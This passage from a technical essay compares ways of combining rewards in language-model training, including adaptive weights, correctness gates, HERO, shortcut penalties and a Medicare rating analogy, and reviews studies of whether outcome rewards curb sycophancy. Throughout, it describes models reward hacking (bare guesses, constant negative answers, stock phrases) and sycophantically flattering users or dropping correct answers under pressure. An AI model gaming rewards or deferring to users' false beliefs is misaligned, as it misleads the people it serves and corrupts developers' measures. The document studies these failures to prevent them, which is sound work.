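The softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, keeps the signals positive. The method multiplies the three together and rescales the results so that the weights average 1. By default, $\lambda$ is 1, $k_s$ and $k_p$ are both 5, and the weights change at every step.

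Suppose all three rewards are either 0 or 1 and none is improving. Accuracy averages 0.3, and format and length each average 0.9. The shortfall signal is then 2.13 for accuracy and 0.31 for each of the others, and the volatility signal is 2.53 for accuracy and 1.33 for each of the others. Accuracy gets a weight of 2.6 and the others get 0.2 each, a ratio of about 13 to 1.

The results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of maths problems, are as follows:

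| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, with accuracy doubled | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Adaptive, with accuracy favoured | 60.2 | 69.8 | 68.7 |

Adaptive weights turned an 18-point loss in accuracy, relative to the untrained model, into a gain of about 5 points. They did so by giving up some of the other two rewards, and the simple average of all three scores was 66.8, compared with 75.4 for fixed equal weights. This trade is worthwhile if accuracy matters most. However, the most accuracy-heavy fixed weights tested had a ratio of 2 to 1, far below what the adaptive method can reach, so a fixed ratio of 10 to 1 might have done as well. The comparison also leaves out training on accuracy alone.

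The benefit was smaller with other training methods. Adaptive weights raised accuracy from 52.5 to 57.2 percent when training normalised each reward separately, and from 54.3 to 57.8 percent under PPO. Removing any one of the three signals from the GRPO version lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The drop is surprising for the progress signal, which lowers a reward's priority by less than 4 percent when that reward's average rises by 0.01 per step. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

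The volatility signal gives more weight to a measure that varies more, which is contrary to Banker and Datar's advice. In their model, the variation is unrelated to effort, but in training, some of it comes from real differences between responses, which the policy can learn from. The adaptive method can't distinguish the two kinds of variation, so it gives more weight to noisy rewards as well as informative ones.

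A more serious problem is that the method can lead training to favour wrong replies when the approval score is flawed. Suppose correctness averages 0.9, and an approval score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If neither is changing, the method gives approval a weight of 1.63 and correctness 0.37. If a flattering wrong reply then scores 0.3 higher on approval than a correct one, it gains 0.49 from approval and loses 0.37 from correctness, so training favours it. With both weights set to 1, it would gain 0.3 and lose 1, so training would favour the correct reply.

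The method would limit the damage, because falling accuracy raises the weight on correctness again. In this example, the correct reply scores higher again once accuracy has dropped to 0.85 and approval has risen to 0.55. Accuracy would probably settle at a somewhat lower level instead of collapsing. But on prompts that the verifier can't check, a fall in accuracy would not affect the averages, so the weights would not move back.

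The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The method assumes that developers put all the rewards on comparable scales, but a preference model's scores have no meaningful zero. If rescaling had given approval an average of 0.8 with the same spread, the weights would have been 1.15 and 0.85, and the correct reply would have scored higher from the start.

Yuan and colleagues caution that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid. Their test with learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence doesn't show how the method handles a flawed reward, because they used the same preference model for training and evaluation. Even by that model's scores, adaptive weights improved the average by only about half a point out of 100. The method puts more pressure on the policy to improve when a score is low, but approval can be low because the policy is correcting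 people who would rather hear that they are right.

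## When is a condition better than a weight?

When rewards are added in a weighted sum, a high enough score on one can make up for a low score on another, whatever the weights. A condition prevents this by giving credit for approval only when the answer is correct. Conditions work better when one quality has little value without the other. Charm, for example, has little value in a wrong answer. Weights are better for qualities that people would trade against each other, such as accepting a little less detail for a much clearer explanation.

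### How a gate changes the reward

In simpler notation, the gate from Li and colleagues is

$$R = V\,\frac{1 + kA}{1 + k}$$

Here $V$ is correctness, $A$ is the secondary reward (not GRPO's advantage), and $k$ sets the size of the bonus for earning both. The table compares the gate at $k = 1$ with a plain average and with the minimum of the two rewards.

| Response | $V$ | $A$ | Average | Gate | Minimum |
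|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secondary only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate differs from the average only in the second row, but that changes which responses GRPO reinforces. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one is correct but long, two are brief but wrong, and five are wrong and long. Under the average, the correct response and the two brief ones each get an advantage of 1.29. Under the gate, the correct response gets 2.65 and the other seven each get −0.38.

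A response that earns only the secondary reward now has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can't be positive. Li and colleagues use this to prove that, in their model with three kinds of response, training converges on responses that aim at correctness. This holds for any starting mix and any positive $k$, as long as honest attempts sometimes succeed. With the settings under which the plain sum led training away from correctness in about 10,000 updates, the gate raised the share of responses aimed at correctness to 99 percent in 395 updates.

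The proof assumes that a response aimed at correctness is as likely to earn both rewards as one aimed at the secondary reward. Without that assumption, a policy can still earn more by accepting a higher risk of error in exchange for approval. Suppose a curt, careful style is right 90 percent of the time and never wins approval, while an agreeable style always wins it but is right only 50 percent of the time. With $k = 1$, the curt style earns 0.45 on average and the agreeable one earns 0.5. With $k = 0.25$, the agreeable style would have to be right more than 72 percent of the time to earn more than the curt one. So $k$ still works as a weight, although a wrong answer no longer earns any reward.

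With a gate, the cancellation problem returns in a milder form because approval scores are continuous. When every response in a group is right, only approval varies, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives it full influence however small $k$ is. On easy problems, the gate therefore trains the model on approval alone, but only to choose among right answers.

### What the gate achieved

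On Qwen3-4B with the reward for brevity, the gate reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.634 for correctness alone and 0.220 for the plain sum. Responses averaged 175 tokens with the gate and 310 with correctness alone. With the planted reward for negative answers, the gate scored 0.632, and the model gave negative answers about as rarely as it did without that reward. On programming problems with a reward for speed, the gate matched the accuracy of correctness-only training (0.595 against 0.593) and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

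The brevity result looks less clear when we divide the responses into the four combinations. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-4B's responses in each, calculated from the rates Li and colleagues report.

| Training reward | Correct and brief | Correct but long | Brief but wrong | Long and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 11.8 | 38.5 | 8.1 | 41.6 |
| Plain sum | 20.7 | 0.0 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
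| Minimum | 20.5 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 |
| Gate | 33.2 | 10.6 | 37.3 | 18.9 |

The gate produced by far the most responses that were both correct and brief. It also raised the share of brief but wrong responses from 8 to 37 percent, although these earned no reward. A model has to choose a short or a long solution before its answer can be checked. Since a correct short solution earned twice as much reward as a correct long one, short solutions could earn more on average even where they failed more often.

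When Li and colleagues varied $k$ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25 and 28 percent with no clear trend, although by the same reasoning a larger $k$ should lower it more. Rewarding correctness alone gave 31 percent, and the plain sum gave 12 percent. The exact value of $k$ seems to matter much less than the weight in a sum does.

The gate helped less on some other models. On Llama-3.1-8B, gating the brevity reward gave 63 percent accuracy, hardly better than the plain sum and well below the 77 percent for correctness alone. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 66 percent with the gate, 58 with the sum and 71 with correctness alone. Brevity and speed are easy to measure, and a model can't earn either reward through flattery, so these results are better evidence for the gate's logic than for how it would work with a preference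 model.

### Choosing which reward to trust

To choose which reward should act as the gate's condition, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far each copy moves from the original. They use the reward that moved the model least as the condition and discard the copies. Their reasoning is that a shortcut is usually something the original model almost never wrote, such as a bare guess or a constant negative answer, so a reward that encourages shortcuts moves the model far from the original.

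The method measures how far each reward moves the model, using the KL divergence per token on text written by the trained copy. On Qwen3-1.7B, the divergence was 3.47 for brevity and 0.29 for correctness. The method picked correctness in every setting, and the other reward moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far. The choice of text matters because the original model's text seldom contains the new shortcut. On Qwen3-4B, using the original model's text would have made brevity look more trustworthy than correctness, with a divergence of 0.15 against 0.68.

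This test could choose the wrong reward if one of the rewards were approval. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the distance is the negative logarithm of how often the original model showed the rewarded behaviour. If the original model agreed with users half the time and solved 5 percent of its problems, the distances would be 0.7 for agreement and 3.0 for correctness, and the test would choose agreement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance doesn't guarantee a sound reward. A developer who already knows that correctness comes first can skip the test and use the gate alone.

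### Why the minimum failed

Taking the minimum of the two rewards also gives no reward for success on the secondary objective alone, but it did about as badly as the plain sum. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B scored 0.219 and answered in nine tokens. With the reward for negative answers, it scored 0.051, and 76 percent of its answers were negative.

But the minimum gives nothing for a correct answer alone either. Before training, only 0.3 percent of Qwen3-4B's responses were both correct and brief. A long correct solution earned 0, the same as nonsense, so the reward did not encourage the model to learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later. A bare guess was sometimes right, and then it earned the full reward. The policy trained with the gate would have scored 0.332 under the minimum rule, compared with 0.205 for the policy trained on that rule. Training on the minimum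 therefore failed to reach a policy that the minimum itself would have rewarded more.

With negative answers, the minimum could exceed 0 only on the roughly 5 percent of problems whose true answer is negative. On the rest, every response received 0, so the reward didn't discourage a habit of answering with negative numbers. The smaller model didn't develop the habit, but it stalled at 0.387, compared with 0.481 for correctness alone.

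Applying the minimum to approval would give an unwelcome correction the same reward as a flattering error. In the primes example, if only the warm reply counts as approved, both replies earn 0 under the minimum, but the correction earns 0.5 under the gate.

Rubric Dropout, another method from 2026, ignores the secondary reward in a random half of the groups. In tests by Li and colleagues, it prevented the collapse in only one of four cases, the negative-answer reward on Qwen3-4B. Using the secondary reward less often seems closer to giving it a smaller weight than to making it conditional.

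### Thresholds on the average

An older alternative sets a target level for a reward instead of a condition on each response. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes and adapts a method that Moskovitz and colleagues published in 2023. The developer trains policies on a reward without constraints and compares their scores with those of a more trusted model to find the point where a higher reward stops meaning better quality. The developer then trains toward that point rather than the highest possible score. For approval, the target would act as a ceiling. In the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, it would be near the approval score at about step 370, when quality stopped improving.

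A developer can also set a floor under accuracy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) subtracts the floor from the reward it applies to, so with approval as the main objective and a floor of 90 percent correct, the training reward becomes

$$R = r_{\text{app}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{out}} - 0.9)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while accuracy is below the floor and falls while accuracy is above it. This can make training oscillate, and the paper contributes a method with a proof that the policy converges.

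The 0.9 cancels within a group of responses to one prompt, so this is a weighted sum whose weight, $\lambda$, changes. In the primes example, the correction scores higher only while $\lambda$ is above 0.8. If the model does well on other problems, $\lambda$ can fall below 0.8, and training then rewards the flattering error.

Li and colleagues tested a threshold on the secondary reward, requiring at least half of responses to earn it. Once the model passed that level, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. Qwen3-4B still ended at 0.222 with the brevity reward and 0.040 with negative answers. Presumably it had already stopped reasoning when the multiplier reached zero, and rarely produced a full solution for the correctness reward to reinforce. The failure shows that even a short period with the wrong incentive is dangerous, but it is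 little evidence about a floor under accuracy, which they did not test.

### Ranking within right and wrong answers

A gate ignores all differences among wrong answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keep those differences but confine them to a narrow band. Their method, HERO, splits the responses to a prompt into those that pass the verifier and those that fail, then uses a reward model to rank the responses within each set:

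$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the answer fails} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

The rank score $s$ runs from 0 for the lowest-scored response in its set to 1 for the highest. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.05, as in the main experiment, wrong answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and right answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, so every right answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

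Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 maths problems with answers a program could check. The table shows average accuracy on four ordinary test sets and accuracy on 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Training | Ordinary tests | Hard-to-check test |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
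| Best weighted sum of three | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sums put 10, 50 or 90 percent of the weight on the verifier, and none came close to HERO. But HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a factor that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Without that factor, HERO scored 60.8 and 69.4, still ahead of the sums. Why the factor helped is unclear, since GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel it.

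Much of HERO's benefit came from ranking the wrong answers, which a gate does not do. Adding that ranking while giving all right answers the same reward raised the scores from 59.4 to 61.4 and from 62.2 to 68.4. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model can still learn from the ranking which attempt came closest.

That works because the reward model was trained to judge mathematics, and it scored right answers above wrong ones in most groups. If a preference model replaced it, groups with no right answer would again train the policy to write the wrong answers people like best, however narrow the band. A developer using approval could set $\alpha$ to 0 and rank only the right answers, which would make HERO much like the gate.

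Even a specialised reward model needs a verifier to constrain it. When Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model alone, using problems with hard-to-check answers, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75 percent to almost zero.

### Penalising known shortcuts

Developers can also leave the main reward alone and subtract points for particular tricks. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) does this for multiple-choice medical questions, where models had learned to state an answer without reasoning or to put their reasoning in the wrong place. If the similarity between the reasoning section and stock phrases such as "the answer is definitely" exceeds a threshold, the model loses points in proportion to that similarity. A second penalty subtracts a fixed amount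 when too many words come before the reasoning section. Tarek and Beheshti report less reward hacking and better-formatted reasoning, with good accuracy.

These penalties are terms in a weighted sum, so the reward for a correct answer can outweigh the penalty for a shortcut. With weights of 1, a correct answer whose reasoning has a similarity of 0.9 to a stock phrase earns 0.1, while an honest attempt that fails earns 0. A larger penalty would reverse that order. But even a large penalty applies only to shortcuts the developer thought of, whereas a gate withholds the bonus from every wrong answer, however it was produced.

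### Medicare's safety cap

Medicare recently added a condition to one of its composites, the Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating. Safety carries 22 percent of the weight in that rating, so a hospital could do badly on safety and still get five stars. A hospital that scored one standard deviation below average on safety and one above on everything else would have a weighted average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

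CMS (2025) announced on 21 November that hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety could no longer receive five stars. The cap took effect with the 2026 ratings and applies to hospitals with at least three safety measures. From 2027, hospitals in that quarter will instead lose one star, though Press Ganey, a company that runs patient surveys, notes that no rating will fall below one star. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) attributes the change to concern about hospitals that had the top rating despite poor safety scores.

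The cap affected 15 hospitals, or 0.5 percent of those rated. CMS estimated from 2024 data that the 2027 rule would have lowered the ratings of 459 out of 2,847 hospitals, according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*.

Both rules are much weaker than a gate. A capped hospital keeps four stars, which only about 42 percent of hospitals reach or exceed, and strong results elsewhere can outweigh the fixed 2027 deduction. Hospitals could also fairly object to the quartile cutoff, because a quarter of them will fall below it however safe hospitals become, and one just below it will lose the same star as the worst.

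Neither rule applies to a hospital without enough safety data. In the 2026 ratings, 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals, about 26 percent, had fewer than three safety measures and were exempt. Medicare's payments under HVBP have no such safety condition.

### What a condition can't do

A gate gives no signal when no response passes, so the model learns nothing from most groups on a problem it rarely solves. This is useful when the model would otherwise learn from approval, but it slows learning on the hardest problems. HERO avoids this loss of signal only if the developer has a second score that distinguishes promising failures from hopeless ones.

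The gate also makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful, because $V$ multiplies everything else. A right answer that the verifier wrongly rejects earns nothing, however clear it is, and a response that gets past the verifier with a shortcut can earn the bonus too. Tao and colleagues tested checking programs on hard-to-check problems and found that one widely used program accepted only 39 percent of right answers. A gate built on it would have given the other 61 percent nothing. Their reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92 percent of right answers but also 46 percent of wrong ones.

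HERO also does worse when its verifier is weak. When Tao and colleagues trained on problems with hard-to-check answers, HERO's lead on the ordinary tests over training with the reward model alone shrank from 5.6 points to 1.7. Training with the verifier alone made the model slightly less accurate.

On prompts with no checkable answer, such as a request for advice on a personal decision, the gate has no value of $V$ to use. If the developer sets $V$ to 0, the model learns nothing from those prompts. If the developer sets it to 1, the reward becomes $(1 + kA)/(1 + k)$, which GRPO's normalisation makes equivalent to approval alone, so the gate has no effect.

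## Do outcome rewards curb sycophancy?

Outcome rewards have reduced sycophancy in experiments where the training prompts included a user pressing for a wrong answer. A final stage of training on ordinary checkable tasks has not reduced it in the open models that researchers have measured, probably because most maths and programming problems contain no user opinion, so agreeing with the user never lowers the model's reward.

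### When approval training makes a model more agreeable

Shapira and colleagues work out when an approval reward increases sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user signals a false belief, and sort the model's possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. When optimization is weak, the covariance formula for small updates reduces to a comparison of two averages. Training increases agreement if

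$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{app}} \mid \text{reply agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{app}} \mid \text{reply corrects}\big]$$

where both averages cover replies from the model as it stood before training.

Any gap between the preference model's average scores for agreeing and correcting replies comes from the people who compared the replies. The preference model can learn which kind to score higher only from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices exactly, agreeing replies score higher on average whenever the log-odds that people choose the agreeing reply, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

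An average of log-odds can differ from a majority vote because a few cases where raters firmly reject a falsehood can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, people choose the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time, and in the tenth they choose it only 1 percent of the time. The average log-odds is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$, so the preference model scores corrections slightly higher on average, although people leaned towards agreement in most pairs.

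Raters may favour a reply that agrees with the user because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem of shared mistakes is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. The thumbs ratings that OpenAI used for its GPT-4o update came from users rating replies to their own prompts.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues divided prompts by whether a preference model scored agreement or correction higher. They sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest approval score. As they sampled more replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Approval training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the prompt. In the one pair of models they compared, the RLHF-trained version was more sycophantic overall than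 the version before RLHF.

Economists have described the same problem in firms. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models an employee who investigates a question and reports to a manager. The firm has no objective way to check the report, so it pays the employee according to how well the report matches the manager's impression. This rewards careful research, because a careful answer is more likely to match, but it also rewards shading the report towards what the manager seems to believe.

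Suppose the employee's research puts the cost of a project at $10 million, and the employee learns that the manager expects $6 million. If pay depends on matching the manager's estimate, the best report is $6 million. If pay depends on how close the report is to the eventual cost, the best report might be $9 million, because the manager's opinion is some evidence about the cost. Moving part of the way towards another person's view is therefore reasonable, but moving further than the view deserves as evidence is sycophancy.

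In Prendergast's model, a firm can get more honest reports by paying employees less for matching their manager's opinion, but then they do less research. If the firm could check the true cost, it could reward accuracy directly and avoid this trade-off. An outcome reward does the same for an AI model, but only on questions a verifier can check.

### How many false beliefs must a verifier be able to check?

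Suppose approval adds 0.5 for agreeing with a false belief, which means people choose the agreeing reply about 62 percent of the time. The outcome reward gives 1 for correcting the belief, but a verifier can check only a share $c$ of prompts where users hold such beliefs. Training adds the two rewards with equal weights.

On a checkable prompt, the correction wins by 0.5. On any other prompt, the agreeing reply wins by 0.5, because approval is the only reward left, just as Medicare shifts the weight of a missing domain to the domains it can score. Assume that the model starts out equally sycophantic on both kinds of prompt, that updates are small, and that nothing it learns on one prompt carries over to another. The average change in agreement is then proportional to

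$$0.5\,(1-c) - 0.5\,c = 0.5 - c$$

Sycophancy therefore falls only if $c$ exceeds one half. Even then, the model becomes more sycophantic on the prompts that the verifier can't check.

Giving the outcome reward more weight may not help. Without normalisation, doubling its weight lowers the threshold from one half to one quarter. Under GRPO, the threshold stays at one half, because each reply in this example earns one of two rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference between them.

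Stronger optimization can raise the share of checkable prompts, $c$, needed for training to reduce sycophancy. Suppose the model agrees with false beliefs 20 percent of the time before training. Long training with a weak KL penalty pushes agreement towards zero on the checkable prompts and towards 100 percent on the rest. The overall rate therefore approaches $1-c$, which is below the original 20 percent only if $c$ exceeds 0.8.

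Adding maths problems to the training data does not raise $c$ unless the problems include a user's mistaken belief. Without one, no reply is more sycophantic than another, so the reward can't select against sycophancy. Ordinary outcome training can reduce sycophancy only if a general habit, such as checking one's work, carries over to conversations with mistaken users.

### What happened after the outcome stage

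A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, which lets researchers look for this carry-over. These open models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then a preference stage, then RLVR. The preference stage typically uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate preference model.

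In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference training. The rate stayed about the same through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

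In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured more kinds of sycophancy. Their first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question after a rebuttal. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50 percent would be neutral. The third checks whether replies to requests for personal advice and similar messages validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

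| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After preferences | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

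Tülu 3's sycophancy barely changed in the last stage, by 1.5 points at most. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on two tests and slightly less on the third. Its largest change was an 11.7-point rise on opinions, which have no correct answer for a verifier to check.

Outcome rewards may not have caused that rise. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, with reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts covering maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. A language model judged the replies that a program can't check. If the Instruct version's last stage also included chat replies scored by a language model, that judge could have rewarded agreement with users' opinions. Rewards for following instructions might also have made the model more compliant in general, but the stage-by-stage scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

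OLMo 2, the previous model in the series, provides a cleaner test. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its last training stage used problems with verifiable answers, such as maths, and rewarded the model only for correct answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo 2's correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The model gave up more of them after each successive training stage, including the last.

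All three models went through the outcome stage after the preference stage, so the results show whether later outcome training removed existing sycophancy, not what would happen if developers used both rewards at once. The researchers also did not compare the outcome stage with a run of the same length that used a different reward. We can conclude only that outcome training on ordinary problems did not noticeably undo sycophancy in these models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

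### Where does the habit begin?

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models sycophantic. If models learn sycophancy before training with a preference model, replacing the preference model with a verifier can't remove it.

Blank and colleagues attribute OLMo 3's sycophancy to its preference stage, in which human preferences played little part. About half of the preference pairs treated a reply from Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. A GPT model helped to select most of the rest. The larger Qwen model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and OLMo 3 learned to give way from the contrast between their replies. When Blank and colleagues trained on the Qwen pairs alone, the model gave way 35 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent when they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's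 replies counted as better.

The preference data contained almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4 percent of the pairs involved more than one turn of conversation. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, so many examples probably each contributed a little.

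Yang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning matters more than preference training. On each of their three tests, the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after the preference stage. Fine-tuning also used far more examples than the preference stage, 17 times as many for OLMo 3.

Both arguments have weaknesses. The ratio of scores understates the importance of the later stages on the opinion test, because a neutral model would score 50, not 0. Measured from 50, OLMo 3 had acquired only 68 percent of its final bias towards the user by the end of fine-tuning, compared with 85 percent when measured from 0. The number of examples is also a poor guide to influence, because DPO learns from the difference between two replies. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 to imitate the preferred replies instead, sycophancy rose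 less than half as much as under DPO.

The large rise that Blank and colleagues found is specific to one way of building preference pairs. Tülu 3's original preference stage, which used replies from many models, slightly reduced how often the model gave way, and Yang and colleagues also found a reduction. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the preference data with the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

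The tests also apply different amounts of pressure. Blank and colleagues used a single short objection, while Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments with citations. Before the preference stage, the fine-tuned OLMo 3 already gave way 60.5 percent of the time under the stronger pressure, so that stage had less room to increase the rate.

Yao and colleagues explain more of the disagreement by separating how much a claim influences a model from how firmly the model holds its answer. They measure firmness as a gap:

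$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

The push is how much this gap shrinks after someone suggests the other answer. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 80 percent and the suggested one 10 percent has a gap of 2.1, measured as the difference between the natural logs of the probabilities. If the probabilities are 98 and 0.5 percent, the gap is 5.3. A push of 2.5 can change the first model's answer but not the second's, even though the suggestion influences both models equally.

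Across 13 checkpoints from five model families, post-training made the margin by which models favored their own answers about 2 to 20 times as large. As a result, they changed their answers less often when the question included a wrong suggestion, even though the suggestion shifted their preferences about as much as before, or more. Outcome training could similarly lower a sycophancy score by making a model more certain, without making it better at judging a user's claim. The model would then also be more likely to keep a wrong answer when a user tried to correct it.

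The models behaved differently in conversation. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pretrained models kept their correct answers. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. When the user named another answer, OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. The released version of Qwen2.5 changed only about a quarter of its own, so post-training doesn't have to produce this much compliance.

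Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that models learn to defer to claims in a question during pretraining, and learn to give way in conversation during post-training. This fits many of the conflicting results, but the split between the two stages may depend on how researchers run the test. Huang and Cai (2026) found in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* that most pretrained models gave way in conversation too. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, a verdict on whether some action was morally wrong, and then had the user disagree. A model may more easily abandon a verdict that someone else wrote than its own answer, and moral questions are often less clear-cut than factual ones.

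Huang and Cai tracked 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. In OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps of adding data that contained instructions. Post-training then changed the effect by at most about 15 points, lowering it in the Instruct version and raising it in the Think version.

Which questions made a model give way depended much more on post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, the released model's answers without pressure only partly predicted which questions would make it give way. Adding the results from the checkpoint after the preference stage removed 85 percent of the remaining error. The outcome stage that followed therefore left most of the model's particular weaknesses in place.

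### Training on prompts where the user is wrong

Outcome rewards have a more direct effect when the training prompts put pressure on the model. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with GRPO using a reward based only on the final answer. They tested two kinds of pressure, one in which the user challenged a correct answer and one in which the user's question included a wrong suggestion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

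| Model | Pressure | Accuracy without pressure | Under pressure, before training | Under pressure, after outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Challenge | 55.6 | 12.4 | 36.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Suggestion | 48.9 | 6.8 | 28.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Challenge | 51.9 | 18.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Suggestion | 48.4 | 8.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Challenge | 57.8 | 13.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Suggestion | 56.7 | 11.5 | 37.0 |

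Outcome training recovered between 37 and 72 percent of the accuracy the models lost under pressure. Some of this gain may come from the models answering better in general, because the comparison doesn't include the trained models' accuracy without pressure. Beigi and colleagues' own method, SMART, also rewards each step of reasoning that makes the model more certain of the correct answer. It did better, reaching 59.6 and 50.3 percent with Qwen2.5.

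The improvement depended heavily on the kind of pressure used in training. After training only on challenges, Llama 2 correctly answered 14.2 percent of the questions that came with wrong suggestions. This was better than the untrained model's 6.8 percent but only half of the 28.0 percent it reached after training on suggestions. Wording also made a large difference. Llama 2 scored 36.6 percent against the challenge it had trained on, but only 16.7 percent when the user said "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect." If training on one wording of a challenge helps so little with another, we shouldn't expect much help from training on maths problems in which no user expresses doubt.

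Outcome training can also make a model more likely to reject correct suggestions from users. Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that each model had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Models trained on outcomes accepted it only 36 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 75 percent for untrained models prompted to think step by step and 65 to 80 percent for SMART.

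If every user in a training set were wrong, a model could earn the full reward on true-or-false questions by always contradicting the user, without knowing anything about the subject. Developers can prevent this by including users who are right, so that the model has to judge each claim.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) found a larger effect on an easier task. They trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions, each accompanied by the user's stated opinion, and tested it on another 100. After training with a reward for correctness alone, adding the user's opinion changed 5 percent of the model's answers, down from 23 percent. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80 to 97 percent. Accuracy without it stayed the same, so the model had not simply learned more facts.

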